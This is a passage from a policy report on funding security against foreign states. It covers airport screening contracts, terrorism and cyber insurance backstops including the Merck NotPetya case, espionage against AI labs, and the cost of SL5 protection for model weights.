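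Catapult looked at four measures over four years and judged that airports with private staff did as well as or better than those with federal staff. Neither study's measures included covert tests. TSA also did not adjust for airport size or layout, or calculate whether the differences could have arisen by chance. When GAO checked again in 2011, TSA had done little about either problem.

GAO then made its own comparison, using four measures from fiscal years 2009 to 2011. The Department of Homeland Security classed the results as sensitive, so they are not public. GAO did report publicly that TSA was not tracking the performance of private screeners as a group, and recommended that it start. Grover (2014), in *Screening Partnership Program*, told Congress that the monitoring had since improved. Congress also ordered an independent study of cost and performance, but GAO found that its conclusions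 covered all the airports in the study even though data was missing for many of them.

The public evidence therefore does not establish whether private or federal screeners find more weapons. There is little reason to expect a large difference anyway, because the law makes the two groups so similar. TSA argued in its 2008 study that contractors with so little freedom over staffing, pay and operations would produce similar results at a somewhat higher price. Catapult recommended giving contractors more freedom, and using them where TSA found it hard to hire or where traffic varied with the season. TSA did not commit to either idea.

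### Who got paid when federal funding lapsed

Two funding lapses in fiscal year 2026 showed a clearer difference between federal and private screeners. Federal screeners had to work without pay during both, first in the government shutdown of fall 2025 and then from February 14 to April 30, 2026, when money for the Department of Homeland Security ran out. During the second lapse, many unpaid federal screeners refused to come to work and passengers waited for hours, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening*. Private screeners were still paid, as Berg (2026) reports in *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*.

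Supporters of private screening can fairly count this in its favor, since checkpoints need staff to operate. But the advantage lasts only while the contractor can pay its staff before the government pays it, and a small company might run out of cash in a long funding lapse. Congress could give federal screeners the same protection by approving their pay in advance.

### The attempt to expand the program

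The Trump administration responded to the lapse by promoting private screening. In May 2026, TSA presented Gold+, a version of the program in which contractors would manage the screening machines as well as the staff. TSA said airports would get new equipment sooner and at no cost to themselves. Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines signed up in July. CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* gives planned start dates between January and May 2027.

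On August 24, TSA (2026) announced that it would replace Gold+ with an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program, without explaining how the new version would differ from the old one. Tampa decided the same day to keep its federal officers. The airport had considered Gold+ partly to avoid disruption in future shutdowns, according to FOX 13 News' *TPA opts out of private security program, keeps federal TSA screening*, so steadier pay was not enough to persuade it. Federal News Network's *TSA to replace 'Gold+' in privatization push* (2026) reports that a proposal from earlier in the year would go further, requiring smaller airports to use private screeners.

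The main union for federal screeners opposes the expansion and says it would endanger the public. The union has jobs to protect, but changing the screeners' employer can weaken security for a time if experienced people leave. An officer in Des Moines told Federal News Network that many colleagues were retiring or leaving, and that new recruits might take a few years to become as proficient. David Cummins, the new head of TSA, defended the existing program as "pro-worker" at his confirmation hearing (Yamat (2026), in *Trump's pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program 'pro-worker'*).

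### Paying for security without employing the guards

San Francisco's airport will soon be a test of whether the government can replace a screening contractor without losing the screeners. Covenant Aviation Security has held the contract since 2002, and VMD is due to take over on December 1, 2026. Covenant has given notice that it will lay off all 1,279 employees, but the airport requires VMD to keep them for a 90-day trial. SFGATE's *TSA Terminates Contractor at SFO After 24 Years* reports that VMD is recruiting them.

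The change is weaker evidence that TSA punishes bad contractors, because it came only after 24 years and Covenant's president described it as the result of normal competition. Covenant challenged the award before GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, but GAO rejected the challenge in February 2026, according to AviationPros' *SFO to Transition Security Screening Contract to VMD Corp*. A government that wants to threaten contractors with replacement must hold regular competitions and be ready to defend its choice.

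The program's long record at San Francisco shows that the government can pay for security without employing the staff. It offers little evidence that contractors will save money, at least while the law requires them to match federal pay and procedures. A contractor free to change both might do better, or might return to paying screeners less than fast-food workers earn.

Passenger screening is also unusually well suited to contracting, because TSA can specify what a screener must do and test the work by sending someone through with a fake bomb. A contract for defending an AI developer's network would be harder to write and enforce, because nobody can list every sign of an intruder in advance, and the government might never learn what the contractor had missed.

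## The case for covering only catastrophic losses, as terrorism insurance does

A factory owner pays for sprinklers and buys insurance for the fires they fail to stop. A company facing foreign hackers could likewise pay for its own defenses and buy insurance for ordinary losses. On this view, the state should pay only after an attack that affects too many companies at once, and causes losses too large, for private insurers to cover.

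Covering only catastrophic losses leaves the company with a reason to prevent attacks, because it still pays for prevention and the first losses. It also costs the government almost nothing in a normal year and requires no government guards or inspectors. After September 11, Congress took over airport screening, but for office towers and stadiums it chose a backstop for insurers' losses, under which the government has not yet had to pay a claim.

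### Why one large attack frightens insurers

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling about $100 million. If the losses are independent, like fires in different towns, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so $150 million in annual premiums would safely cover it.

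Now suppose the only danger is a single cyberattack that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would hit half the companies. Each company still faces a 1 percent risk, and the average loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owes $5 billion in the other. It would need 33 years of premiums to cover that, and the attack could come in the second year. A government can bear such a loss more easily because it can borrow the money afterwards and recover it from taxpayers or policyholders over many years.

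Insurers usually reduce the risk of many customers claiming at once by covering customers in different countries, since an earthquake in Japan does not damage buildings in Ohio. But malicious software can spread to both places within minutes. Insurers also lack the records they need to set prices. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, quotes an insurance lobbyist, Jimi Grande, who said that terrorists adapt to defenses and that secrecy rules keep data on attempted attacks from insurers. Both problems also apply to attacks by foreign intelligence services.

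Insurers have excluded war from their policies for centuries, partly because they cannot calculate the risk. Whether a war exclusion applies can depend on who attacked and why, which is often hard to establish after a cyberattack.

### Merck and the NotPetya attack

In June 2017, malware later called NotPetya entered the network of Merck, an American drug maker, through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. Hackers had broken into the software's maker and hidden the malware in its updates. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. It displayed a ransom demand, but the British and American governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer.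 The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its 26 property policies, which provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The policies covered every risk they did not exclude and expressly counted corrupted data as damage. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack, and the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action motivated by ill will.

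The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected this reading in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a non-military company's accounting software, whoever launched it. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

Courts had decided earlier cases on the same two points, whether the action was military and who the attacker was. The exclusion applied to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it. But a federal appeals court found that it did not apply to losses from rockets that Hamas fired from Gaza, because Hamas was not acting as a government at the time.

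Eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million when the appeals court ruled. New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear their appeal, but they settled confidentially with Merck in January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the announcement came days before the hearing. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer Zurich in 2022, so Zywave, an insurance information company, counts the two Merck rulings as the only case law on the question.

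The rulings favor policyholders, but the appeals court declined to say which cyberattacks the old exclusion might cover, and courts in other states need not follow it. Merck also waited six and a half years for the dispute to end. A smaller company with the same share of its income at stake could have gone bankrupt before then, even with a policy that covered the loss.

### The exclusions required by Lloyd's

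The trial judge in the Merck case pointed out that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had done nothing to change their wording. Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers sell cyber cover, had its members change it. In August 2022, Lloyd's told them to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialized cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. (Merck's policies were property insurance, for which Lloyd's had already demanded clear wording on cyber losses.)

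At a minimum, the policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide which state was responsible.

Insurers may still cover smaller attacks by foreign states. A carmaker's policy can pay if a state's hackers stop its production, but the exclusion applies if they shut down a country's banks and hospitals, even though a company caught up in that attack may have lost no more than the carmaker. Lloyd's has thus excluded the losses most likely to bankrupt an insurer, and without public cover, companies must bear those losses themselves.

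To decide who was behind a cyberattack, some model clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association published for insurers gave the most weight to the view of the government of the country where the damaged computers were. Until that government named the attacker, insurers could rely on a reasonable inference. Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Under such a clause, a diplomatic decision to accuse another state, or to stay silent, could help determine whether thousands of companies get paid.

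### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

After September 11, insurers and the reinsurers that cover them largely stopped selling terrorism insurance. Lenders often require it before financing a large building, so construction suffered. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover, which customers may decline. In return, the government promises to pay part of the insurers' losses.

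Suppose a terrorist attack causes a $2 billion loss for one insurer and affects no others, and that insurer collected $1 billion in premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance last year.

| Step | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism after consulting the attorney general and the homeland security secretary | Assumed |
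| Trigger | Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in a year | Met |
| Deductible | The insurer first pays an amount equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year | Insurer pays $200 million |
| Shared layer | The government pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20% | Government pays $1.44 billion, insurer $360 million |
| Cap | The program covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year | Not reached |
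| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies | Policyholders later pay about $2.02 billion |

The insurer bears $560 million, or 28 percent of the loss. The government pays the other 72 percent at first, but when losses are below an industry-wide threshold, the law requires it to recover 140 percent of what it paid. Businesses that buy commercial insurance would therefore repay the $1.44 billion plus another $576 million. For an attack of this size, the backstop works like a forced loan to those businesses, and taxpayers make money before interest and administrative costs.

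Taxpayers would bear much more of the loss in a catastrophe. Suppose insured losses reach $100 billion, insurers bear $40 billion of that, and the threshold for compulsory recovery is $50 billion. The government pays $60 billion but must recover only the $10 billion between the insurers' share and the threshold. The surcharge is set at 140 percent of that amount, so it brings in $14 billion and leaves taxpayers with $46 billion, unless the Treasury chooses to collect more. Above the cap, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe more, so some victims might not be fully compensated unless Congress acted.

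The government charges insurers nothing in advance, and critics can fairly say that this weakens the incentive to prevent attacks. An insurer normally has reason to demand better security from its customers because it pays for their losses. In the example, however, each dollar of loss avoided above the deductible saves the insurer only 20 cents, which may not justify an inspection that would be worthwhile if the insurer bore the whole loss.

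### When a foreign state's cyberattack would qualify

To count as terrorism under the act, an attack must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must cause damage in the United States (with a few extensions, such as American airliners abroad) and aim to coerce the American public or government. Total property and casualty losses must exceed $5 million. In 2007 Congress removed a requirement that the attacker act for a foreign person or interest, but nothing in the definition excludes foreign states. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that specialized cyber policies could fall within the program.

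The act has never been applied to a cyberattack, so the answers below are judgments from its wording.

| Hypothetical attack | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A state cuts off electricity to an American city and demands an end to sanctions | Probably, if the Treasury secretary certifies it |
| Software aimed at another country spreads by accident to American companies | Probably not, because the attacker did not mean to coerce Americans |
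| A state's hackers lock a company's files purely to collect a ransom | Probably not, because the aim is money |
| A state secretly copies a company's designs | Almost certainly not |
| A state attacks American networks during a war that Congress has declared | No, except for workers' compensation |

NotPetya resembles the second case, so one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history might not have qualified. The purpose test makes sense for a terrorism program but fits a cyber catastrophe poorly, because a company's losses do not depend on what the attacker wanted.

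Certification alone would not guarantee payment, because the program reimburses insurers only for losses their policies cover. If a policy excludes an attack that cripples a country, the insurer owes its customer nothing and the government has no loss to share. The Lloyd's exclusions could therefore block federal help when companies most need it. Cyber cover sold as professional liability insurance, which pays when customers sue over faulty services, also falls outside the program.

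The Treasury secretary has never certified any attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Supporters point out that the program has cost taxpayers almost nothing in more than two decades. The program has evidently helped keep insurance available, but nobody knows how quickly it would certify an attack or pay claims.

### Renewal after 2027

The program expires on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034. The Senate passed its own version without opposition on September 28. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that both extensions would last seven years but differ on key thresholds. The two chambers had apparently not agreed on a final law by early December.

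The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. It would also require the Treasury secretary to announce within 30 days that a review had begun, and would let the secretary say publicly that an event was not under review. Policyholders would learn sooner whether federal help was possible, but these changes would not remove the requirement that an attacker intend to coerce Americans.

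Insurers want Congress to renew the terrorism insurance program before the end of 2026 because they are already negotiating policies that run past 2027. BOMA International (2026), which represents commercial building owners and managers, says that a two-week lapse around New Year 2015 put some borrowers in technical default and slowed financing. The group has an interest in cheap insurance, but its account shows how withdrawing a backstop can disrupt lending even without an attack. Even so, Congress can renew this program for several years at a time, while CISA's free services depend on yearly funding.

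### Proposals for a federal cyber backstop

In June 2022, GAO found that private insurance and the terrorism insurance program might not cover large losses from a catastrophic cyberattack. It recommended that CISA and the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office jointly assess whether the risk to critical infrastructure justified a federal insurance response. GAO said that any such response should clearly define what it covers, require specific security measures, and have dedicated funding.

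The Treasury asked for public comments that September on which incidents would count as catastrophic, whether companies should have to meet security standards, and whether to adapt TRIA or build something new. In March 2023, the Biden administration promised in its national cybersecurity strategy to explore a backstop. The Treasury discussed possible designs with insurers and researchers at a conference that November.

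No federal cyber backstop has followed. Recamara (2026), in *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, reports that in September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren still listed cyber risk and nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as unresolved gaps. Congress chose to renew the existing program first, which was easier because insurers, lenders and property owners already agreed on it.

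A cyber program would need a different test from TRIA's. It could pay out when losses passed a set amount, regardless of who launched the attack or why. That would avoid the disputes in the Merck case, but the government would be liable for much more, because the program would also cover criminals' attacks and perhaps large accidental outages. A test limited to foreign states would be cheaper, but someone would again have to establish who launched the attack.

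Private investors have yet to show that they can replace a government in covering the largest losses from cyberattacks. Insurers have begun to sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a cyberattack causes losses above an agreed level. The British insurer Beazley issued one for $45 million in January 2023, less than half a percent of the estimated damage from NotPetya. Skeptics worry that public cover would displace the private market while it is still developing, and they may be right about moderately large losses.

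Security requirements would partly answer the complaint that a backstop rewards carelessness. For example, a company might have to protect its accounts and keep backups to qualify. But someone would have to check, and checking can be slow, expensive and unpopular, as it has been with CMMC.

### British reinsurance

Britain has a similar backstop for terrorism but charges for it in advance. Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by the insurance industry, began in 1993 after bombings by the Irish Republican Army drove other reinsurers from the market. Insurers bear the first part of a loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest. Pool Re in turn pays the Treasury for a promise to lend it whatever it needs if its money runs out, and it would repay any loan over time.

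Britain's Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without needing the Treasury's money, so it is better tested than the American program, though mostly against bombings. Insurers pay it premiums every year, which builds up a fund before an attack, whereas the American program collects its surcharge afterwards. Advance premiums can also reward security if they are lower for well-protected buildings.

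Since 2018, Pool Re has covered physical damage from terrorists' cyberattacks, such as a fire that starts when hackers disable a machine's cooling system. It does not cover lost data or an outage without physical damage. British law ties terrorism to organizations that try to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence, so an attack by a state's own hackers would be hard to fit within the scheme.

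### The loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and did not begin restarting production until October. The hackers who claimed responsibility appeared to be criminals, not a state. Small suppliers that sold mainly to the company had no orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies major incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

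Pool Re did not cover the losses because the attack was not terrorism and caused no physical damage. Press reports at the time said the company had no cyber insurance either. In late September, almost four weeks into the shutdown, the government announced that it would use an existing program for exporters to guarantee a commercial bank loan expected to provide up to £1.5 billion. The company was to repay the loan over five years and use the money to support its suppliers.

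A guarantee costs the government much less than a grant if the borrower is likely to repay. If the government had guaranteed the full £1.5 billion and faced a 2 percent chance of losing it all, the expected cost would have been £30 million before fees. The loan also left the company responsible for its own losses, which fits the view that owners should pay for ordinary damage.

Suppliers could not count on the improvised help beforehand, and some needed cash before ministers had decided. It also helped a large company that had reportedly gone without insurance, while its insured competitors had been paying premiums. Other companies may now expect similar treatment if they employ enough people. Rules set in advance could make help depend on having insurance and basic security, although a government might still rescue an important employer that had neither.

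### Money cannot make a secret secret again

The main objection to relying on insurance is that money cannot repair some losses. Merck could rebuild its computers and restart its factories, and a payment could replace the income it lost meanwhile. But if a foreign state's spy copies a weapon design or a model's weights, the owner still has the original but can never again be sure that the foreign state does not have a copy.

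Ordinary insurance also covers theft by copying poorly. Merck's policies counted the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data as damage, but a thief who copies a file does none of these. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigating a break-in, notifying customers and defending lawsuits, but exclude the lost value of trade secrets. Insurers have good reason to avoid that risk, because the owner may not discover the theft for years and nobody can say exactly what the secret was worth.

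A government could create a backstop that compensated companies for stolen secrets. Shareholders would recover some money, but the foreign state would still have the secret, and anyone the state later used it to harm might receive nothing. A company sure of compensation would also have less reason to spend money on preventing theft.

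## Do frontier AI developers need public money?

Compensation cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, so a frontier AI developer has to prevent it. The views described so far differ first on whether developers need help paying for prevention. That depends on what foreign states are trying to take and how the cost of stopping them compares with what developers can afford.

### The threat on record

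On September 8, 2026, CISA, NSA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to questions. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

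American officials and companies had made similar accusations before. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April White House warning that such copying lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused several of the same companies earlier in the year.

Two other cases involve employees. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He was starting his own company in China at the time and later applied to a government talent program in Shanghai. The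 department's list of what he stole does not include model weights.

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and the case is unresolved. OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Safak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

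Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had Saudi backing (Deccan Chronicle, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026) and that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). But the indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, and he denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). In November the judge questioned whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case in October as a sign of how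 far people will go, but he did not call it state-sponsored (Asianet Newsable).

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the government was not doing enough to protect AI companies from spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said Chinese intelligence officers would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying inside American companies.

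None of these cases involves the known theft of a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a careful thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's judgment that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to some weights, though outsiders cannot check this.

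### Copying a model without stealing its weights

Better security for model weights would do little against distillation, because a Chinese company could still collect the model's answers through an ordinary customer account and train its own model on them. Distillation yields only an imitation, though, while stealing the weights yields the model itself.

The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. Watching for dishonest customers is a normal cost of selling online, as fraud detection is for banks, so it is a weak reason to spend public money. Sharing intelligence is different because the Chinese companies spread their questions across many providers and resellers, so each provider sees only part of the campaign. The government can help combine what the providers see at little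 cost.

Copying a model in this way may not be illegal. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether distillation violates American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

Distillation also works only on models that the copier can use. Lohn, a researcher at CSET, pointed out in April 2026 that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. If developers keep their most capable models to themselves for longer, spies will have more reason to try to steal the weights. Lohn also thought China's motives were mixed, because Beijing wants to build its own industry and fears depending on foreign technology that could contain hidden flaws.

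The case for public money therefore rests mainly on protecting weights and the research behind them.

### What SL5 requires

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Model weights would sit in even more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, that run only approved software. A physical limit on how fast data can leave would slow any thief who got past the other defenses. For example, if a model's weights filled one terabyte and the link carried only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take almost four months.

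The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American agencies handle intelligence secrets. They would generally have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off. Two people with the highest level of internal approval would have to be present at all times.

A developer can buy much of this, but in most areas it also needs something that only a government has. The table combines the draft standard with Sella Nevo's SL5 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

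| Area | What a developer can buy | What only a state can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tamper-resistant chips, once manufacturers make them | Anti-tamper technology that the government has been reluctant to share |
| Staff | Interviews, reference checks and monitoring | Security clearances and government vetting |
| Testing | Private teams that imitate attackers | Exercises by NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA using their own secret methods |
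| Warnings | Commercial reports on hackers | Intelligence from inside foreign services |
| Catching spies | Internal investigations and dismissal | Powers to search, arrest and prosecute |

The OpenAI case shows the division in the last row. The company found the recorder, identified a suspect and fired him on its own. But searching his personal computer required a federal investigation, and prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on it, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI.

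More money for developers would not buy anything in the right-hand column, and some items in the middle column are not yet for sale. Thiergart and colleagues write that current AI chips fall short of SL5, partly because manufacturers do not design them to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so a developer that waits until it needs them will not be able to buy them in time, however much it spends.

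### Cost and time

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost for one developer to reach SL5. RAND's figure of up to $1 billion is the attacker's budget for an SL5-class operation, and the defender's cost could be much larger or smaller.

The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers should then be able to switch on the protections within three to six months of deciding to. It also thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

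Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House. Agencies would fund research on secure chips and software, improve staff screening, and study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. The government would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. If the pilots succeeded, it would work with private partners to build full-scale data centers, which it would own much as it owns the national laboratories.

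The Institute for Progress proposal puts the cost of the full-scale data centers at "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no budget for the research, the pilot sites, or the sprint as a whole. The institute's separate proposal on hidden malicious behavior in AI models, *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, calls for a $250 million pilot. That figure is of little use for estimating the cost of SL5, which involves construction and new hardware.

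The "tens of billions" figure also probably overstates the cost of security, because a large AI data center is expensive even without special protection. Suppose an ordinary one costs $30 billion and an SL5 version costs $36 billion. Security then accounts for only $6 billion, and a government that paid the full $36 billion would mostly be buying the developer's computers.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are cheaper to include in data centers from the start, and that some cannot be added later. Companies are already building data centers quickly, so each year of debate about who should pay may raise the eventual cost.

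SL5 would also slow researchers down. Staff could not write and test code interactively inside a weight enclave, and each enclave would have to fit within one facility. Large transfers between enclaves would be made on encrypted drives instead of over a network. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several distant data centers, which an AI company might want to do. For a developer racing its competitors, a delay of several months could cost more than the building, but no public estimate of that cost seems to exist either.

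### What developers can afford

The largest developers could probably afford a security bill of $6 billion. Tom's Hardware, in a separate 2026 article, put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for the year. Alphabet, which owns Google, later raised its own plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. The extra $6 billion in the example would be about 3 percent of Alphabet's planned spending for the year. These figures are company plans rather than audited results, and much of the money will go to cloud services and other businesses.

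OpenAI's position is less certain. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which estimates a year's sales from the current pace of business, was close to $70 billion. The figure came from unnamed sources, not audited accounts. If OpenAI spread the $6 billion over three years, it would pay $2 billion a year, or about 3 percent of that revenue.

However, a company can sell $70 billion of services and still lose money if it spends more than that on chips, electricity and staff. A developer that loses money may still be able to pay for security. Investors who fund its chips in the hope of future profits could fund its security too. If the loss comes from rapid expansion, it is partly a choice, and the developer could expand a little more slowly to free up money for security.

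Lohn argues that a smaller developer with annual revenue of $500 million, one of the thresholds in California's AI safety law, can afford some cybersecurity without excessive hardship. He is probably right about ordinary defenses. But a bill of $2 billion a year would be four times that developer's revenue, so it could reach SL5 only by renting space in a secure data center that someone else had built.

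### The case against a subsidy

Opponents of a subsidy can argue that whoever profits from a dangerous asset should pay to guard it. With a subsidy, taxpayers who own no shares in a developer would pay to protect other people's investment. Security would cost the largest companies little compared with what they already spend on data centers.

The industry also wants other favors. Lohn lists some that the country may grant, including energy and water, financial backing for data centers, and relief from regulation. He thinks Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them support. On this view, developers owe security in return for public help, and it makes little sense for the public to pay for that security too.

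Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, takes a more favorable view of public spending. He compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities and calls for the government to vet their staff and audit their data centers. He would present the security spending as a "strategic co-investment by the government". But the nuclear comparison supports his case for strict rules more than his case for public money, because American nuclear operators must adopt safeguards to keep their licenses and Britain bills its operators for armed police.

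Public money might also just replace what developers would have spent anyway.

### The case for a subsidy

Supporters start with Nevo's point about competition, which helps explain why a company might not buy SL5 protection on its own even if it can afford it. When Nevo wrote his proposal, Google DeepMind had promised only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

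A law that applied to every American developer would remove the disadvantage at home at no cost to the treasury, but it would not bind developers abroad. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to trail American ones by about half a year, so a security regime that delayed American research by three months could halve that lead. Supporters of the regime would answer that a single theft could eliminate it. A subsidy can reimburse a developer's expenses but cannot make up for lost research time.

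The argument for public research funding is stronger. If one company pays to discover how to make AI chips resist physical attack, or how to detect poisoned training data, its competitors may benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The *AI Forge Report* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly argues that AI research for national security is underfunded when it has no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA is responding with a joint program that brings together universities, frontier AI companies and government. Developers could also pool money for such work, but they would have to agree on how to split the cost, and a company that refused to join might still benefit.

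Supporters can also point to the harm that a theft would do to the rest of the country. By itself, this harm justifies a legal requirement as much as a subsidy, but it becomes a better reason for a subsidy when the government wants protection earlier than the company does. Both Nevo and the SL5 task force want the country to have the option of SL5, even if developers never use all of it. A developer has little commercial reason to build security it may never use. If the government wants that security ready in case a model turns out to be dangerous, it's reasonable to ask the government to pay for at least part of it.

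### What would settle the question

The most useful missing fact is how much more an SL5 data center costs than an ordinary AI data center. If the difference is a few percent, the largest developers can pay it, and a law could require them to. If security doubles the price, even a rich company might reasonably ask for help or build abroad. A small pilot site could provide a first estimate before anyone commits tens of billions of dollars.

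A pilot could also measure how much the restrictions slow researchers down. Two similar teams could do the same work for several months, one under SL5 rules and one under the company's usual rules. A large delay would strengthen the case for common rules, and for using the strictest protections only on the most dangerous models.

Congress could require audited accounts from each developer before approving a grant. These would show how much cash the developer has left after paying for its computing, and how much of its spending already goes to security. Congress could also ask intelligence agencies, in private if necessary, whether a foreign state has already stolen a frontier model's weights and, if so, how. The developer should have paid for a better login system if the thief used a stolen password, but more money for the developer might not have helped if the thief was a trained agent who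 had passed every private background check.

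## What AI developers can get from government now, and whether new law is needed

Even a frontier AI developer that can afford any security on the market needs some help from the state, such as checks of its staff against intelligence files. Some writers think agencies can offer most of this help under their present powers. Others say that existing programs serve other kinds of companies, and that no agency can make an unwilling developer improve its security without a new law.

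### Which programs admit an AI developer

| Program | Can a frontier AI developer use it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's services for defense contractors | Yes, if it has a defense contract or non-public Defense Department information | They stop mainly common attacks |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Anyone can read its published guidance | Guidance leaves the work to the company |
| CISA's vulnerability scanning | Probably, as an information technology company | It checks only internet-facing equipment |
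| CISA's CyberSentry monitoring | Only if CISA selects it | It has few partners and faces a proposed budget cut |
| Clearance through DCSA | Yes, if government work requires classified information | It protects the government's secrets, not the company's |
| Model testing by the Commerce Department | Yes, by agreement | It examines the model, not the company's defenses |

CISA's position is the least clear, because AI developers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a developer can reasonably ask for a scan. But no agency is specifically responsible for AI companies, as the Department of Energy is for electric utilities. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton said after the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force that digital infrastructure is critical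 infrastructure, but his remark does not create a sector.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to give infrastructure operators more cybersecurity help. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, and mentions AI companies mainly as partners who will help find flaws in other people's software.

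### Eligibility through defense contracts

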